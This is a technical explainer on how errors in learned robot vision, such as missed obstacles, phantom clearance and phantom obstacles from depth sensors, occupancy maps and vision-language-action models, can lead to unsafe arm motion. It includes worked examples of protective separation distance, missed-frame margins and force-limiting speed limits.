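# Perception errors in learned robot vision: hallucinated and missed obstacles, and how they lead to unsafe motion

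## How a robot turns images into motion, and the ways its picture can be wrong

Robot perception is the software that works out from sensor readings which objects surround a robot and where they are. For most of the history of industrial robotics, arms needed little of it because engineers taught them a few fixed positions, clamped the workpieces in place and fenced off the cell. An arm that picks from a cluttered shelf or works beside people has no fixed positions to repeat, so it depends on cameras and, increasingly, on neural networks (programs that learn from examples to turn an input such as an image into an output such as a list of objects). The robot uses these to work out which parts of the space ahead are empty, and when the result is wrong, it moves according to a wrong picture of its surroundings.

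*SCOUT* (2026), a study of planning among hidden objects, tested a Boston Dynamics Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, in front of a shelf 0.90 m wide, 0.40 m high and 0.36 m deep. The gripper carries a colour camera and a distance sensor. Suppose such an arm must fetch a soup can from the back of the shelf. A cereal box stands in front and hides a jar from the camera.

### From light to distance

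An ordinary photograph holds colour and brightness but no distances. Depth sensors supply those, as a depth image with one distance per pixel.

A stereo sensor has two cameras side by side. Software looks for the same physical point in both images, and nearer points shift more between them. The distance is Z = fB/d, where f is the focal length in pixels, B the gap between the cameras and d the shift in pixels. With f = 700 and B = 6 cm, a point 0.6 m away shifts by 70 pixels, and a matching error of one pixel changes the estimate by about 9 mm. At 2 m, the same error changes it by about 10 cm. Points are also hard to match on surfaces with little visible detail, such as the plain white back of a shelf. According to *Commodity RGB-D Sensors* (2019), stereo depth maps get worse as colour and texture decrease, and in dim light.

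Structured light replaces one of the cameras with a projector that casts a known pattern of stripes or grids onto the scene. The camera records how surfaces deform the pattern, and the same triangulation gives the distance. Blank walls are no longer a problem because the pattern gives them texture. Mehta, Sharma and Thiyagarajan (2025), in *Large Language Models and 3D Vision for Intelligent Robotic Perception and Autonomy*, list sunlight, reflective surfaces and interference from other sensors as weaknesses of the method.

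Time-of-flight sensors measure distance by timing light. Horaud, Hansard and colleagues (2020), in *An Overview of Depth Cameras and Range Scanners Based on Time-of-Flight Technologies*, distinguish cameras that time a pulse's round trip from cameras that send a continuous wave and measure its phase shift on return. Light travels a metre and back in 6.7 nanoseconds, so a timing error of 0.1 nanoseconds produces a distance error of 1.5 cm. Corners cause errors because light that bounces off several surfaces arrives late. All of these sensors can return no distance, or the distance to the wrong surface, where light passes through glass.

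Neural networks then do several jobs. A detector draws a box around each object and names it. A segmentation network labels every pixel. NVIDIA's *technical details* for its mapping software describe one that separates people from the static scene so that the two go into different maps. Depth completion fills in missing or wrong distances in a depth image, while monocular depth estimation predicts distances from a single ordinary image. Whole-scene reconstruction produces geometry for everything in view, and sometimes for what is out of view. *Imagine-TAMP* (2026), for example, uses a generative model to propose plausible shapes behind clutter. If a detector misses the jar, the robot has no label for it, though the depth sensor may still register a surface there, but if a depth network gets the jar's distance wrong, the surface moves or disappears in the robot's picture of the scene.

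### From distances to a map, and from the map to a path

*cuRoboV2* (Sundaralingam, Murali and Birchfield, 2026) describes the complete process from images to motion on a real arm. A stereo camera feeds a neural depth estimator, which produces 15 depth images a second. Software removes the arm's own body from each image and merges the rest into a three-dimensional model with 2.5 mm cells. It then uses this model to compute a coarser grid of 2 cm cells, each of which stores the distance to the nearest surface. The planner represents the arm as a set of spheres, and a posture is free of collision if the stored distance at each sphere's centre is larger than that sphere's radius. The planner then looks for a smooth movement that meets this condition throughout, and the motors carry it out.

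The *Planning Scene Monitor* in MoveIt, a widely used open-source package for planning arm movements, follows the same order, with an occupancy map as the middle step. The map divides space into small cells, each marked free, occupied or unknown. A single distance reading of 0.50 m along a line of sight marks the nearer cells free and the cell at 0.50 m occupied. The cells beyond it stay unknown rather than free, because no light came back from them.

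Most maps store a probability in each cell. *STEAP* (2018), a motion planner, starts every cell at 0.5, which stands for no information, and raises or lowers that value with each reading. If a single hit means "occupied" with probability 0.7, each further hit multiplies the odds by 7/3, and three hits bring the cell to 0.93. One hit and one equally strong miss return a cell to 0.5, the same value as a cell that no sensor has observed. *Is it Worth to Reason about Uncertainty in Occupancy Grid Maps* (2022) avoids this confusion by keeping cells of uncertain occupancy separate from unknown ones. MoveIt's map can also store probabilities, but the software does not currently use them, so the planner does not account for how strong the evidence is.

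After this point, no later step uses the image. The planner must find a path whose swept volume, all the space the robot's body and load pass through, stays clear of obstacles in the map. Whether the arm hits the jar depends on how the software treats the jar's cells.

### Missed obstacles, phantom clearance and phantom obstacles

A missed obstacle is a real object that is absent from the robot's picture of its surroundings, such as the jar behind the cereal box. Phantom clearance is occupied space that the system reports as free. A phantom obstacle is an object that the system reports although nothing is there, such as a second soup can that is really a reflection in a shiny shelf wall. The arm then takes a detour or leaves behind a can it could have reached.

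A missed obstacle does not always produce phantom clearance. No sensor reading reached the jar's cells, so they are unknown. If the planner keeps out of unknown cells, the arm goes around the hidden region, or the robot moves the box aside and looks again. Either way, it avoids the jar it missed. If the software instead counts unknown cells as free, the planner sends the arm through them and into the jar.

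Systems differ in how they treat space the robot has not observed. *STEAP* counts cells whose occupancy probability is still 0.5 as occupied, on the grounds that this is safer. *UniManip* (2026), an arm planner that works from a single view, blocks every cell beneath an occupied one, which keeps the gripper out of places like the unobserved hollow under a basket's rim. *cuRoboV2* treats an unobserved cell as outside all objects by default, and the cell restricts the arm only if it is close to a surface the camera recorded. Nav2's *Costmap 2D*, a mapping component for mobile robots, treats unknown space as free unless the setting for tracking it is turned on. *Is it Worth to Reason about Uncertainty in Occupancy Grid Maps* describes this optimistic assumption as a traditional approach for ground robots.

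A single view from the front leaves the space behind every object unknown. Some planners treat that space as free, because treating it as occupied can put a soup can out of reach in a shelf only 0.36 m deep. Assuming unseen space is free is less risky for a wheeled robot, because its sensors usually face the direction of travel and it can replan as the unknown region shrinks. The assumption is riskier for an arm reaching behind a box, since the arm often blocks the robot's view.

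In *Task and Motion Planning for Execution in the Real*, Pan, Shome and Kavraki (2024) describe software that fills the region hidden behind each object with points, then shrinks the filled region towards its centre by an adjustable ratio ε. The software treats the hidden region as empty at ε = 0 and as entirely solid at ε = 1. The researchers used 0.6 for every hidden region in their experiments with a real Fetch robot. This value is a working compromise, not an estimate of how often something stands in the hidden part.

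Even a planner that avoids unknown cells can miss an obstacle. If the cereal box is moved away, the jar is in plain view, but the depth sensor might still get no return from it. If a depth-completion network then fills the hole with the distance of the shelf's back wall, the map marks every cell up to the wall, including the jar's, as observed and free. Unseen space is again treated as free, but this time the error occurs inside the network, so the planner gets no warning.

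In *Volumetric Occupancy Mapping With Probabilistic Depth Completion for Robotic Navigation* (2020), completing the depth image let the robot map considerably more free space than the raw readings did, while the volume wrongly marked free stayed relatively low. But even a small error by volume can be unsafe for an arm. A one-litre jar takes up less than 1% of this shelf's 130 litres, so a map could miss the whole jar and still have less than 1% of the volume wrong.

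The invented stretch of back wall is a hallucination, meaning a confident output that the evidence does not support. The term covers invented empty space as well as invented objects. The jar behind the box was not a hallucination, because the map did not mark its cells as either free or occupied. The shapes that *Imagine-TAMP* proposes behind the clutter are not hallucinations either, as long as they are treated as guesses. The planner uses them to compare strategies and updates its estimates with new observations. The same guesses would become hallucinations if they were passed to a collision checker as measured free space. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, include visual hallucination among the early errors that can spread through planning and become apparent only when the robot later touches something.

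### A good picture used badly

Some collisions have nothing to do with perception. Even with a perfect map, a planner can leave the object in the gripper out of the swept volume, or check the path only at isolated instants and miss a collision between them. Sundaralingam and colleagues measured the effect of checking only at isolated instants when they transferred recorded human movements to a simulated humanoid, which involved no camera. A method that checked each frame separately met the limits on joints, self-collision and ground contact 89.5% of the time. A method that also checked between frames met them 96.6% of the time, but followed the original movement less closely.

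The same split appears in vision-language models (VLMs), networks that take images and text and answer in text. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) examined how VLMs judge collisions and found that overlooking objects was not their main failure. In one case, a wall filled the arm camera's view during a collision, but the model discounted the wall because the robot's body was behind the camera. In others, the model treated a person's closeness as a collision although the person was standing still or outside the robot's path. Adding depth readings is not enough to fix these errors, because the models fail to relate the scene correctly to the robot's own body.

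With an explicit map, an engineer can tell a map error from a planner error after a near miss by entering the objects' true positions in the map and running the planner again. If the new path would still hit an object, the fault is in the planner.

### Models with no map to inspect

That test has nothing to check in a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that turns images and an instruction directly into robot movements. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, explain that developers build a VLA by training a vision-language model further to output actions. *Physical AI* (2026) describes the usual components. A vision encoder converts each camera image into a few hundred tokens, which are lists of numbers. A language backbone, typically with 2 to 7 billion parameters in open models, combines them with the instruction, and an action module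 produces the next stretch of movement. Kadam and Parsa write the model as π(A | o), where o contains the images, the instruction and the robot's joint state, A is a chunk of future actions, and no term represents free or occupied space.

*MOSAIC* (Shi, Mahdavian and colleagues, 2026) says that most VLAs leave depth, proximity and free space "to be inferred implicitly". *LENS* (2026) adds that these models have no explicit mechanism for enforcing physical constraints. On the shelf, a VLA may reach around the cereal box because it registered an obstacle there, or because the arms in its training data tended to approach from the left. The movement looks the same in both cases, and if the arm then breaks the jar, nobody can tell directly whether the model missed the jar or registered it and moved badly. Most VLAs also take in only the current images, so an obstacle now hidden by the arm's elbow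 is missing from their input, whereas an occupancy map can retain it.

Some designs do expose part of how the model interprets a scene. Kadam and Parsa describe MolmoAct, which outputs a coarse depth description and an editable path before it outputs actions. Shi and colleagues trained a VLA to mark the target, the destination and the surrounding obstacles in the image, and added depth from a scene-reconstruction network. Task success in cluttered scenes rose by 5.1%. They added depth only for the target and the destination because they found that representation unsuitable for obstacles, and steered the model's attention towards obstacles instead. An obstacle mask shows an engineer where in the image the model has placed an obstacle, but it does not mark free space, and nothing forces the robot to avoid the marked area.

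### Working near people without a fence

Robots that share space with people protect them mainly in two ways. In speed and separation monitoring, sensors track the person, and the robot slows down or halts automatically (a protective stop) before it can reach them. The smallest gap that still lets the robot stop in time is called the protective separation distance. It depends on how fast the robot and the person are moving and how long the robot takes to react and brake. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it too weak to injure, through low speed, limited motor force, light construction and rounded edges.

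The effect of a perception error depends on whether the robot protects people by keeping its distance or by limiting its force. If safety relies on distance, missing a person removes the protection altogether, while detecting a phantom person only causes an unnecessary stop. If the robot limits its force, an arm that fails to detect a hand still bumps into it, but gently. Limiting force reduces the arm's speed and payload, and whether it keeps contact safe depends on what the gripper holds. An arm sorting foam chips can brush against a worker repeatedly without harm, but if the same arm holds a blade, even weak contact is unsafe. Protection then has to come from keeping the person away, using sensors that do not miss the hand.

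## Working out when a wrong picture becomes a dangerous movement

Most perception errors hurt nobody. A jar missing from the map does no damage while the arm works at the other end of the shelf, and missing a person for a thirtieth of a second may do no harm if that person is three metres away. To find the errors that matter, an engineer works out whether each one could lead to a contact. That depends on what the map has wrong, whether the arm will pass through that place, how long the error lasts, how fast the arm and any person are moving, and what could still stop the robot.

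The space to check is larger than the planned path, because an arm keeps moving for a moment after it receives a stop command. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* treats this stopping movement as a separate swept volume that includes the tool and any attached parts. While braking, an arm that carries a long panel can hit something outside its planned path.

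When a vision network misses a person, whether anything else can stop the robot depends on how engineers have connected the camera. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, used a camera and a pose-estimation network to record where workers stood in two production cells. A separate laser scanner stopped the robot, and the network's output was used only for a proposal that a safety engineer reviewed. If the network missed a person, the proposal would be worse, but the scanner could still stop the robot. Pippera Badguna, Arab and Kodavalla (2025), in *A Virtual Fencing Framework for Safe and Efficient Collaborative Robotics*, used a person detector on a single camera to slow and stop a UR16e arm. No other sensor in their set-up detected people, so the arm would keep running if the detector missed someone.

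### The protective separation distance

When a person can walk up to a moving arm, the protective separation distance shows how much error the robot can afford. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), whose second part is ISO 10218-2, took over most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066, an earlier specification for robots that work with people, and gives the distance an annex of its own, Annex L. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, compared the old and new documents and found that the formulas had moved into this annex, which is now a binding part of the standard. Bajrami and colleagues add that the 2025 revision refined the calculation, so anyone designing a real cell should take the details from the current annex. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation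 Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give the form in ISO/TS 15066:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

For example, a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards an arm that is moving towards them at 1.0 m/s. The system takes 0.1 s to react, and the arm then brakes at a constant rate and stops in 0.3 s.

| Term | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person walks while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.64 m |
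| S_r | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| S_s | How far the robot moves while braking | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 = 0.15 m |
| C | How far a body part can reach into the monitored space before the sensor registers it (intrusion distance) | with Z_d and Z_r, 0.20 m |
| Z_d | Error in the person's measured position | included above |
| Z_r | Error in the robot's own position | included above |
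| S_p | Protective separation distance | about 1.09 m |

More than half of the total is the distance the person walks, because they keep going until the arm has stopped. A standard worst-case walking speed is 1.6 m/s, and designers who choose a lower one get a much smaller distance. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) calculates about 0.35 m for a slow arm (0.3 m/s), but it assumes that people approach at only 0.8 m/s because the workspace is small. With 1.6 m/s, the same calculation gives 0.53 m.

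The reaction time runs from the moment the person crosses the line, so it includes taking the image, running the network and passing on the command. Bricher and Müller (2025), in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, measured this delay for four networks. The robot's controller flashed a light bulb in front of the camera, and they timed how long the robot took to slow to a safe speed. The delay was longest when the bulb lit just after the camera had taken an image, because most of the processing then had to run twice. The worst delays ranged from 305 to 812 milliseconds, during which a person walks 0.49 to 1.30 m.

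The most accurate network was also the slowest. Compared with the fastest of the four, it reduced the depth error by about 5 cm, but the person could walk another 81 cm before the robot had slowed down. Newer processors would shorten all these delays, but a designer who picks a network by accuracy alone may need a longer separation distance.

The intrusion distance is harder to set for a camera than for a light barrier. For a barrier, the usual formula is C = 8(d − 14) in millimetres, where d is the size of the smallest object the device can detect, so d = 30 mm gives C = 128 mm. Bricher and Müller left this term out for their camera because one pixel covers less than 1 cm at a distance of 4 m, and they counted depth error under Z_d. Omitting the term may understate the distance needed, because pixel size determines the smallest object the camera can resolve, but the network may need a whole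 forearm in view before it labels anything as a person.

### What missed frames cost

Suppose the camera takes 30 images a second and the network starts missing the person just as they cross the 1.09 m line. The person and the arm approach each other at 2.6 m/s, so the gap shrinks by 8.7 cm with every missed frame. This uses up the 0.2 m allowance in about 0.08 s, between the second and third missed frames.

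| Missed frames | Distance lost | Gap when the network finds the person | What happens if the person keeps walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.09 m | Arm stops 20 cm short |
| 2 | 0.17 m | 0.92 m | Arm stops 3 cm short |
| 3 | 0.26 m | 0.83 m | Contact with the arm still moving at 0.12 m/s |
| 5 | 0.43 m | 0.66 m | Contact at 0.43 m/s |
| 10 | 0.87 m | 0.22 m | Contact at 1.0 m/s, before braking starts |

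These speeds are for the arm alone, so the person's walking speed must be added. The two-frame case also stays within the 0.2 m allowance only if nothing else has used it up. If a worker's hand is 10 cm ahead of the body part the camera detected, and the camera places that part 10 cm too far away, the two distances use up the allowance before the network misses a frame.

A designer who expects gaps in detection should count them as reaction time. Allowing for ten missed frames lengthens the separation distance from 1.09 m to 1.96 m. For comparison, Bajrami and colleagues proposed cutting the safety distance in one of the cells they studied from 1.744 m to 1.435 m to save space and time.

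### Flickers, lasting misses and wrong positions

When a detector loses an obstacle for one or two frames, the robot moves a known distance in that time, and software can cover the gap by remembering the last detection. The virtual fence that Pippera Badguna and colleagues built does this. The arm slows when the detector finds a person near the side of the image and stops when the person is in the middle half. It returns to normal speed only after three seconds without a detection, which would cover ninety missed frames at 30 frames a second.

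The same timer becomes a hazard when a miss outlasts it. If a worker crouches behind a fixture and the detector misses them for more than three seconds, the arm returns to normal speed while they are still next to it. The timer also doesn't protect someone the detector has not yet found, because the arm slows down only after a first detection.

Long misses are more common than one would expect from the error rate for single frames, because whatever causes a miss usually lasts longer than one frame. If a network missed a person in 5% of frames and each miss were independent, ten misses in a row would happen about once in ten trillion tries. But Bricher and Müller found that one of their methods, human body recognition, did not detect a body at all in certain poses, and a person may hold such a pose for as long as the job takes.

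One defence is to require a human decision before the arm restarts. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a cell in which a light curtain, a row of beams across the open side, stops a humanoid robot. The robot stays stopped until an operator has cleared the area and confirmed this on a panel. With the same rule, a camera-based monitor could lose track of a person after the stop without restarting the robot. The rule would not help if the monitor never detected the person.

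With a position error, the monitor finds the person in every frame but puts them in the wrong place. The effect is easiest to see in a version of the formula that gives the highest permitted speed at a measured distance S. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, write it as:

v_max = √(v_h² + (a·T)² − 2a(C − S)) − a·T − v_h

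Here v_h is the person's speed, T the reaction time, a the robot's braking deceleration, and C a combined allowance for intrusion and uncertainty. With their values (1.6 m/s, 0.15 s, 2.5 m/s² and 0.25 m), the arm may move at 1.02 m/s when the person is 1.5 m away and must stand still at 0.49 m. If the person is really at 1.3 m but the camera reports 1.5 m, the arm runs at 1.02 m/s when the limit is 0.84 m/s. A steady offset like this does not grow with every frame as a miss does, so an allowance can cover it if someone has measured how large it gets. If the camera instead reports the person as closer than they are, the arm only moves more slowly than it needs to.

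### Glasses, trapped hands and dropped loads

The formula was written for people, who approach the robot. A wine glass on a table doesn't move, so the walking term drops out, and the arm in the example needs only 0.25 m plus the allowance for uncertainty to stop in front of it. But usually nothing triggers the stop, because safety monitors are designed to detect people, and only the planner's map protects the glass. If the glass is missing from the map when the planner computes the path, it stays missing for the whole movement unless the robot updates the map on the way.

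Collision detection in the arm's joints stops the robot too late to keep it from knocking over a glass. Bricher and Müller set their robot to stop when the external torque on any joint exceeded 20 newton-metres. At a reach of 0.8 m, that corresponds to a push of 25 newtons, and a wine glass tips over at a small fraction of that force.

Fixed objects also affect how badly a person gets hurt. Hartmann and colleagues explain that the standards distinguish transient contact, in which the body part can recoil, from quasi-static contact, in which it is clamped in place. A robot that hits a hand in open space pushes it aside, but a hand in front of a shelf post can be trapped against it. If the map shows free space where the post stands, the planner may choose a path that closes the gap between the robot and the post, crushing a hand that the risk assessment assumed would only be bumped. An error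 about a fixed object can therefore lead to injury even if the robot has located the person perfectly.

The arm's speed is also a poor guide to the danger when the arm drops its load. Suppose the map puts a shelf edge 3 cm too low, and the arm catches the 2 kg pot it is carrying on that edge. If the pot slips out of the gripper and falls one metre, it lands at 4.4 m/s, however slowly the arm was moving and whatever limit was set on its motor force.

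### How phantom obstacles cause harm

Phantom obstacles make a robot stop or go around them, which is mostly safe for an arm on a fixed base with a light load. With a heavy load, hard braking strains the fixture and the workpiece, and Bajrami and colleagues note that these limit how sharply a large robot may brake. For a robot on legs, stopping can itself cause an accident. If a safety system cuts the power to a walking humanoid, the robot falls over, possibly onto someone. Ding and colleagues therefore command a balanced standstill instead, which depends on the robot's own balancing software continuing to work.

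Swerving around a phantom obstacle can also be dangerous. In simulations that ran for 15,000 seconds each, Parma and colleagues compared a controller that stayed on its path and slowed or stopped for people with one that could swerve around them. The first completed 41 laps of its task and the second 994, so there is a strong commercial incentive to allow swerving. But the swerving arm strayed far from its planned path, and the researchers warn that such detours can make the arm hit fixed structures or confuse the operator. A controller restricted to a corridor around the path deviated 63% less on average. If an arm detects a phantom on its left while a real worker stands on its right, an unrestricted detour can take it towards the worker.

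A stop can also keep someone trapped. If a robot arm has pinned a worker's forearm against a bench, the worker needs it to back away. A phantom obstacle behind the arm makes the planner treat the way back as blocked, and a phantom person triggers a protective stop that holds the arm in place. Moving can also cause harm. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a robotaxi in San Francisco misread its situation, pulled over when it should have stayed still, and dragged a pedestrian along the street. After contact, the right response depends on exactly what the robot is touching, which perception has to identify from very close range, often with the arm blocking the view.

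The slowest way perception errors lead to harm is through their effect on staff. A detector that reports a phantom person in one frame per 10,000 would still stop the arm about eleven times an hour at 30 frames a second. The arm loses time braking, restarting and getting back up to speed at each stop, and if the cell requires a manual reset, someone also has to walk over. Workers who have learned that the monitor is usually wrong have a reason to switch it off, and then it can't protect them from real hazards. The problem is familiar enough that the 2025 standard includes guidance on preventing people from bypassing safeguards at manual loading stations, according to Hartmann and colleagues.

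Software that waits for three detections in a row before it stops the arm will discard most one-frame phantoms, but it will also make every genuine stop two frames late. In the worked example, this delay uses up 17 cm of the 20 cm allowance. The designer can compensate for the delay with a larger separation distance, but the arm will then stop for more people who are merely walking past, and those stops annoy the staff too.

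### When force limiting still protects

If the monitor misses a person, power and force limiting is often the last protection left. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) gives the highest speed at which the robot may touch someone as:

v_max = (F_max / √k) · √(1/m_r + 1/m_h)

F_max is the force the body part can tolerate, k its stiffness, m_h its mass and m_r the robot's moving mass. For a 40 kg torso, the permitted speed falls by 62% if the robot's moving mass rises from 2 to 20 kg. For a free hand of 0.6 kg, it falls by only 11%, because the robot pushes so light a hand away. This doesn't apply to a hand pressed against a table, which can't move away.

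The resulting speed limits can be very low. Bricher and Müller measured contact forces and pressures for a collaborative KUKA arm driving screws, and derived limits of 50 mm/s for the head and lower legs, 100 mm/s for hands, chest and upper arms, and 200 mm/s for thighs. These limits assume clamping, which is the stricter case. In the table of missed frames, the example arm touches the person at 120 mm/s after three missed frames, which is above the limit for a clamped hand, and at ten times that limit after ten.

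So force limiting backs up a faulty monitor only if the arm was moving slowly enough before the error. An arm that speeds up because its camera detects nobody nearby loses that protection. Keeping the arm slow at all times also slows the work. When Bricher and Müller ran the screwdriving task constantly at the lowest permitted speed, a cycle took 35 seconds, compared with about 23 seconds for the best camera-based version. They tested one task with one person, so the size of the gap will differ elsewhere, but most workplaces will have an incentive to rely on the camera. Hartmann and colleagues expect separation monitoring or physical separation to remain the better choice for applications that need higher speeds.

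Even at low speed, force limiting protects people only if the arm is light and the tool is blunt. According to The Robot Report, this restricts which grippers and payloads such robots can use. A load's size doesn't determine how dangerous it is. ISO contrasts a hot metal bolt, which is small but harmful, with a box of paper tissues, which is large but harmless. The bolt burns a hand at any speed, so an arm carrying it has to stop before it reaches the person.

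## How sensors and maps lose real objects

A sensor can stop a robot arm for a person only if it detects them. Some real objects are missing from the sensor data before any neural network processes it, because of how their surfaces interact with light. Others are lost later, when ordinary software cleans up the distance measurements and enters them in the occupancy map.

### Glass, mirrors and polished metal

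Depth sensors work best on surfaces that scatter light in all directions, such as cardboard, because some of that light always reaches the camera. A clear glass pane reflects only about 8% of the light that hits it straight on and lets nearly all the rest through. A structured-light projector casts its pattern onto whatever is behind the glass, and a stereo camera matches points in the background instead of on the pane. Light from a time-of-flight sensor passes through the pane, bounces off the wall behind it and returns through the pane, about 85% as strong as it would be without the glass. The sensor then reports the distance to the wall, and the signal is strong enough to pass a quality check.

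Depth readings for transparent objects vary with the sensor. Weibel, Sebeto and colleagues write in *Challenges of Depth Estimation for Transparent Objects* that structured-light sensors tend to return no depth for these objects, while stereo cameras with a projector can recover a few points along the edges. In the worst case, the sensor returns the depth of the surface behind the object, and the robot may move unsafely as a result.

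They also measured the size of the errors, using an arm to move a RealSense D435, a stereo camera with an infrared projector, around 23 scenes of glass and plastic objects. Afterwards, they coated the objects with matt paint and scanned them to get their true shapes. Only 43% of the pixels on the objects had a distance within 5% of the true value, which is 2.5 cm at half a metre. For about a third of the pixels, the distance was missing or more than 25% off. Results were similar for plastic and glass, so distance readings for a clear plastic tray warrant as much caution as those for a wine glass.

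Mirrors and polished metal reflect light in a single direction, so often none of it returns to the sensor. If the reflected light hits another object and then returns, the sensor measures the distance along the whole path. For example, if a polished post 0.6 m away reflects light onto a box 0.4 m further along the path, the sensor reads 1.0 m. The map then marks the post's cells as free and adds a phantom obstacle behind the post.

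In *Beyond RGB-D*, a survey of robot perception around glass and mirrors, Ameen and Baskaran report that maps made with laser scanners can mix real objects with mirror images and points measured through glass. They add that one distance per pixel may not be enough when several surfaces lie along the same line of sight. For example, a pixel that correctly records the distance to a wall omits the glass pane in front of it.

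### Dark surfaces, strong light and repeating patterns

A sensor that emits its own light can detect a surface only if enough of that light returns. The amount that returns is proportional to the surface's reflectivity and falls with the square of the distance. A black sleeve that reflects 5% of the light at 1 m therefore returns only as much as a white board that reflects 80% at 4 m.

According to Microsoft's *Azure Kinect DK depth camera*, this time-of-flight camera sets a pixel's distance to 0 if the signal is too weak, if it is strong enough to saturate the pixel, or if it mixes light from several surfaces, as often happens in corners. A surface that has no depth reading from one viewpoint can reappear from another, so moving the camera may help.

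Sunlight can wash out a projected pattern, but it often helps stereo. According to RealSense's *Tuning depth cameras for best performance*, the company's stereo cameras work better in bright light because it brings out surface texture and allows exposures of about a millisecond, which reduces motion blur. But if the sun or its reflection enters the picture, automatic exposure darkens the whole image to compensate, and everything else can turn black. A robot arm beside a window could lose sight of most of its workbench for as long as the reflection lasts.

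Repeating patterns confuse stereo cameras because several matches fit equally well. The example camera from the first section has a focal length of 700 pixels and 6 cm between its lenses, so a wire mesh 0.6 m away shifts by 70 pixels between the two images. If the wires are about 9 mm apart, the pattern repeats every 10 pixels, and a shift of 60 pixels fits just as well. That match puts the mesh at 0.70 m, so the space it actually occupies and the 10 cm behind it appear free.

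RealSense cameras compare the best match for each pixel with the second best and leave the pixel blank if the two are too similar. The user sets how different they must be, and requiring a larger difference removes more wrong distances but leaves more missing ones. The company also suggests tilting the camera by 20 to 30 degrees. This probably helps because the software searches for matches along the image rows, and tilting changes how a repeating pattern lines up with those rows.

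### Thin, close and hidden objects

A 3 mm cable at 1 m is about two pixels wide in the example camera. Stereo software compares small patches of the image, and since the background fills most of each patch, the software can assign the background's distance to the cable. A cable that runs parallel to the line between the two lenses is even harder to measure, because it looks the same along its whole length and the software has no distinct point to match.

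Time-of-flight cameras are less reliable at the edges of objects, where a pixel collects light from both the foreground and the background. Microsoft's camera blanks such pixels, and fast motion increases their number. Nearly every pixel on a thin cable is an edge pixel. Boston Dynamics' *Hazard Avoidance*, written for developers, warns that the Spot robot's ordinary obstacle detection might miss thin wires and glass walls, and describes how software can add them to the robot's map.

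Very close objects fall outside a stereo camera's search range. If the example camera's software tries shifts of up to 128 pixels, it can't correctly match anything nearer than 0.33 m. Lowering the resolution reduces the minimum distance but also the precision. RealSense also has a setting that moves the whole range closer, but then the camera misses objects beyond the new far limit, which can be as near as the old minimum.

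The published minimum range for a camera isn't always clear. For the D435 at the same resolution, RealSense's tuning guide gives 16.8 cm in one place and 19.5 cm in another. *Advice*, a thread on the company's support forum, gives an official minimum of 28 cm, which may refer to a higher resolution. Anyone who mounts such a camera on a robot arm's wrist should measure the limit, because the gripper may be only 15 cm from the lens. The fingers would then close inside the blind zone, where a person's hand could be.

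A robot arm can also block its own camera. Wang and Kasaei (2025), in *Fast Trajectory Planner with a Reinforcement Learning-based Controller for Robotic Manipulators*, used a UR5e arm with a depth camera fixed at head height. The moving arm sometimes hid part or all of the scene, which degraded the map and affected planning. They report that the planner succeeded consistently in real-world tests "given stable perception", which the arm's own movement can disrupt.

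A robot with several cameras can still have blind areas. Spot has five depth cameras, but Boston Dynamics' *How Spot Avoids Obstacles* describes blind areas that extend outwards from each hip. The front blind areas end about 2 m away, while the rear ones continue beyond the cameras' range. The operator may not notice these gaps because the ordinary camera images on the screen can overlap where the depth coverage does not. Spot remembers obstacles that pass into a gap, but it can miss one that stays in the gap throughout the approach.

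MiR's *Obstacle detection* gives a similarly frank list for a wheeled robot that steers itself around obstacles.

| Condition | Safety laser scanners | 3D cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent objects | Poor detection | Poor detection |
| Reflective objects | Inaccurate readings possible | Poor detection |
| Thin objects, such as pallet forks | Only if they cross the scanning plane, 200 mm above the floor | Unreliable detection |
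| Repeating patterns | Not listed | Unreliable distances |
| Strong direct light | Phantom obstacles possible | Phantom obstacles possible |
| Low objects | No detection below the scanning plane | No detection below 30 mm, plus 10 mm per metre of distance |
| Area covered | Full circle | In front of the robot only |

MiR tells customers not to count the 3D cameras as a safety measure in their risk assessment. For glass walls, which neither sensor detects reliably, it recommends physical barriers or additional obstacles that the safety system can detect.

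### What the map does with a missing reading

RealSense recommends a setting for autonomous robots that blanks every doubtful distance, because it considers false depth much worse than no depth. Its example is a robot walking across lava, which must be certain that it is stepping on solid rock. If a reading is missing, that robot can stay where it is. An arm needs empty space to move through, so a blank pixel is safe for it only if the map does not turn that pixel into free space. RealSense also acknowledges that overly strict settings could make a robot miss a real obstacle.

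Suppose the jar on the shelf is made of glass and stands 0.60 m from the camera, with the back wall at 0.85 m, and the camera returns no reading for the jar's pixels. The simplest mapping software skips blank pixels, so map cells that no other reading has reached stay unknown. Whether the arm may enter them depends on the planner's rule for unknown space.

Other software treats a missing return as a sign that nothing is within range and marks the whole line of sight as free. This makes sense for a laser scanner in a large hall, where most missing returns come from open space. On the shelf, it marks the space occupied by the jar and the wall behind it as free.

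Treating a missing reading as occupied avoids this phantom clearance, but without a distance the software has to block the entire line of sight. A few black or shiny patches could then put most of the shelf out of reach. A programming mistake can have a similar effect. If the software reads the 0 in a blank pixel as a real distance, it places an obstacle at the lens. The arm then does not move, so testers notice the mistake.

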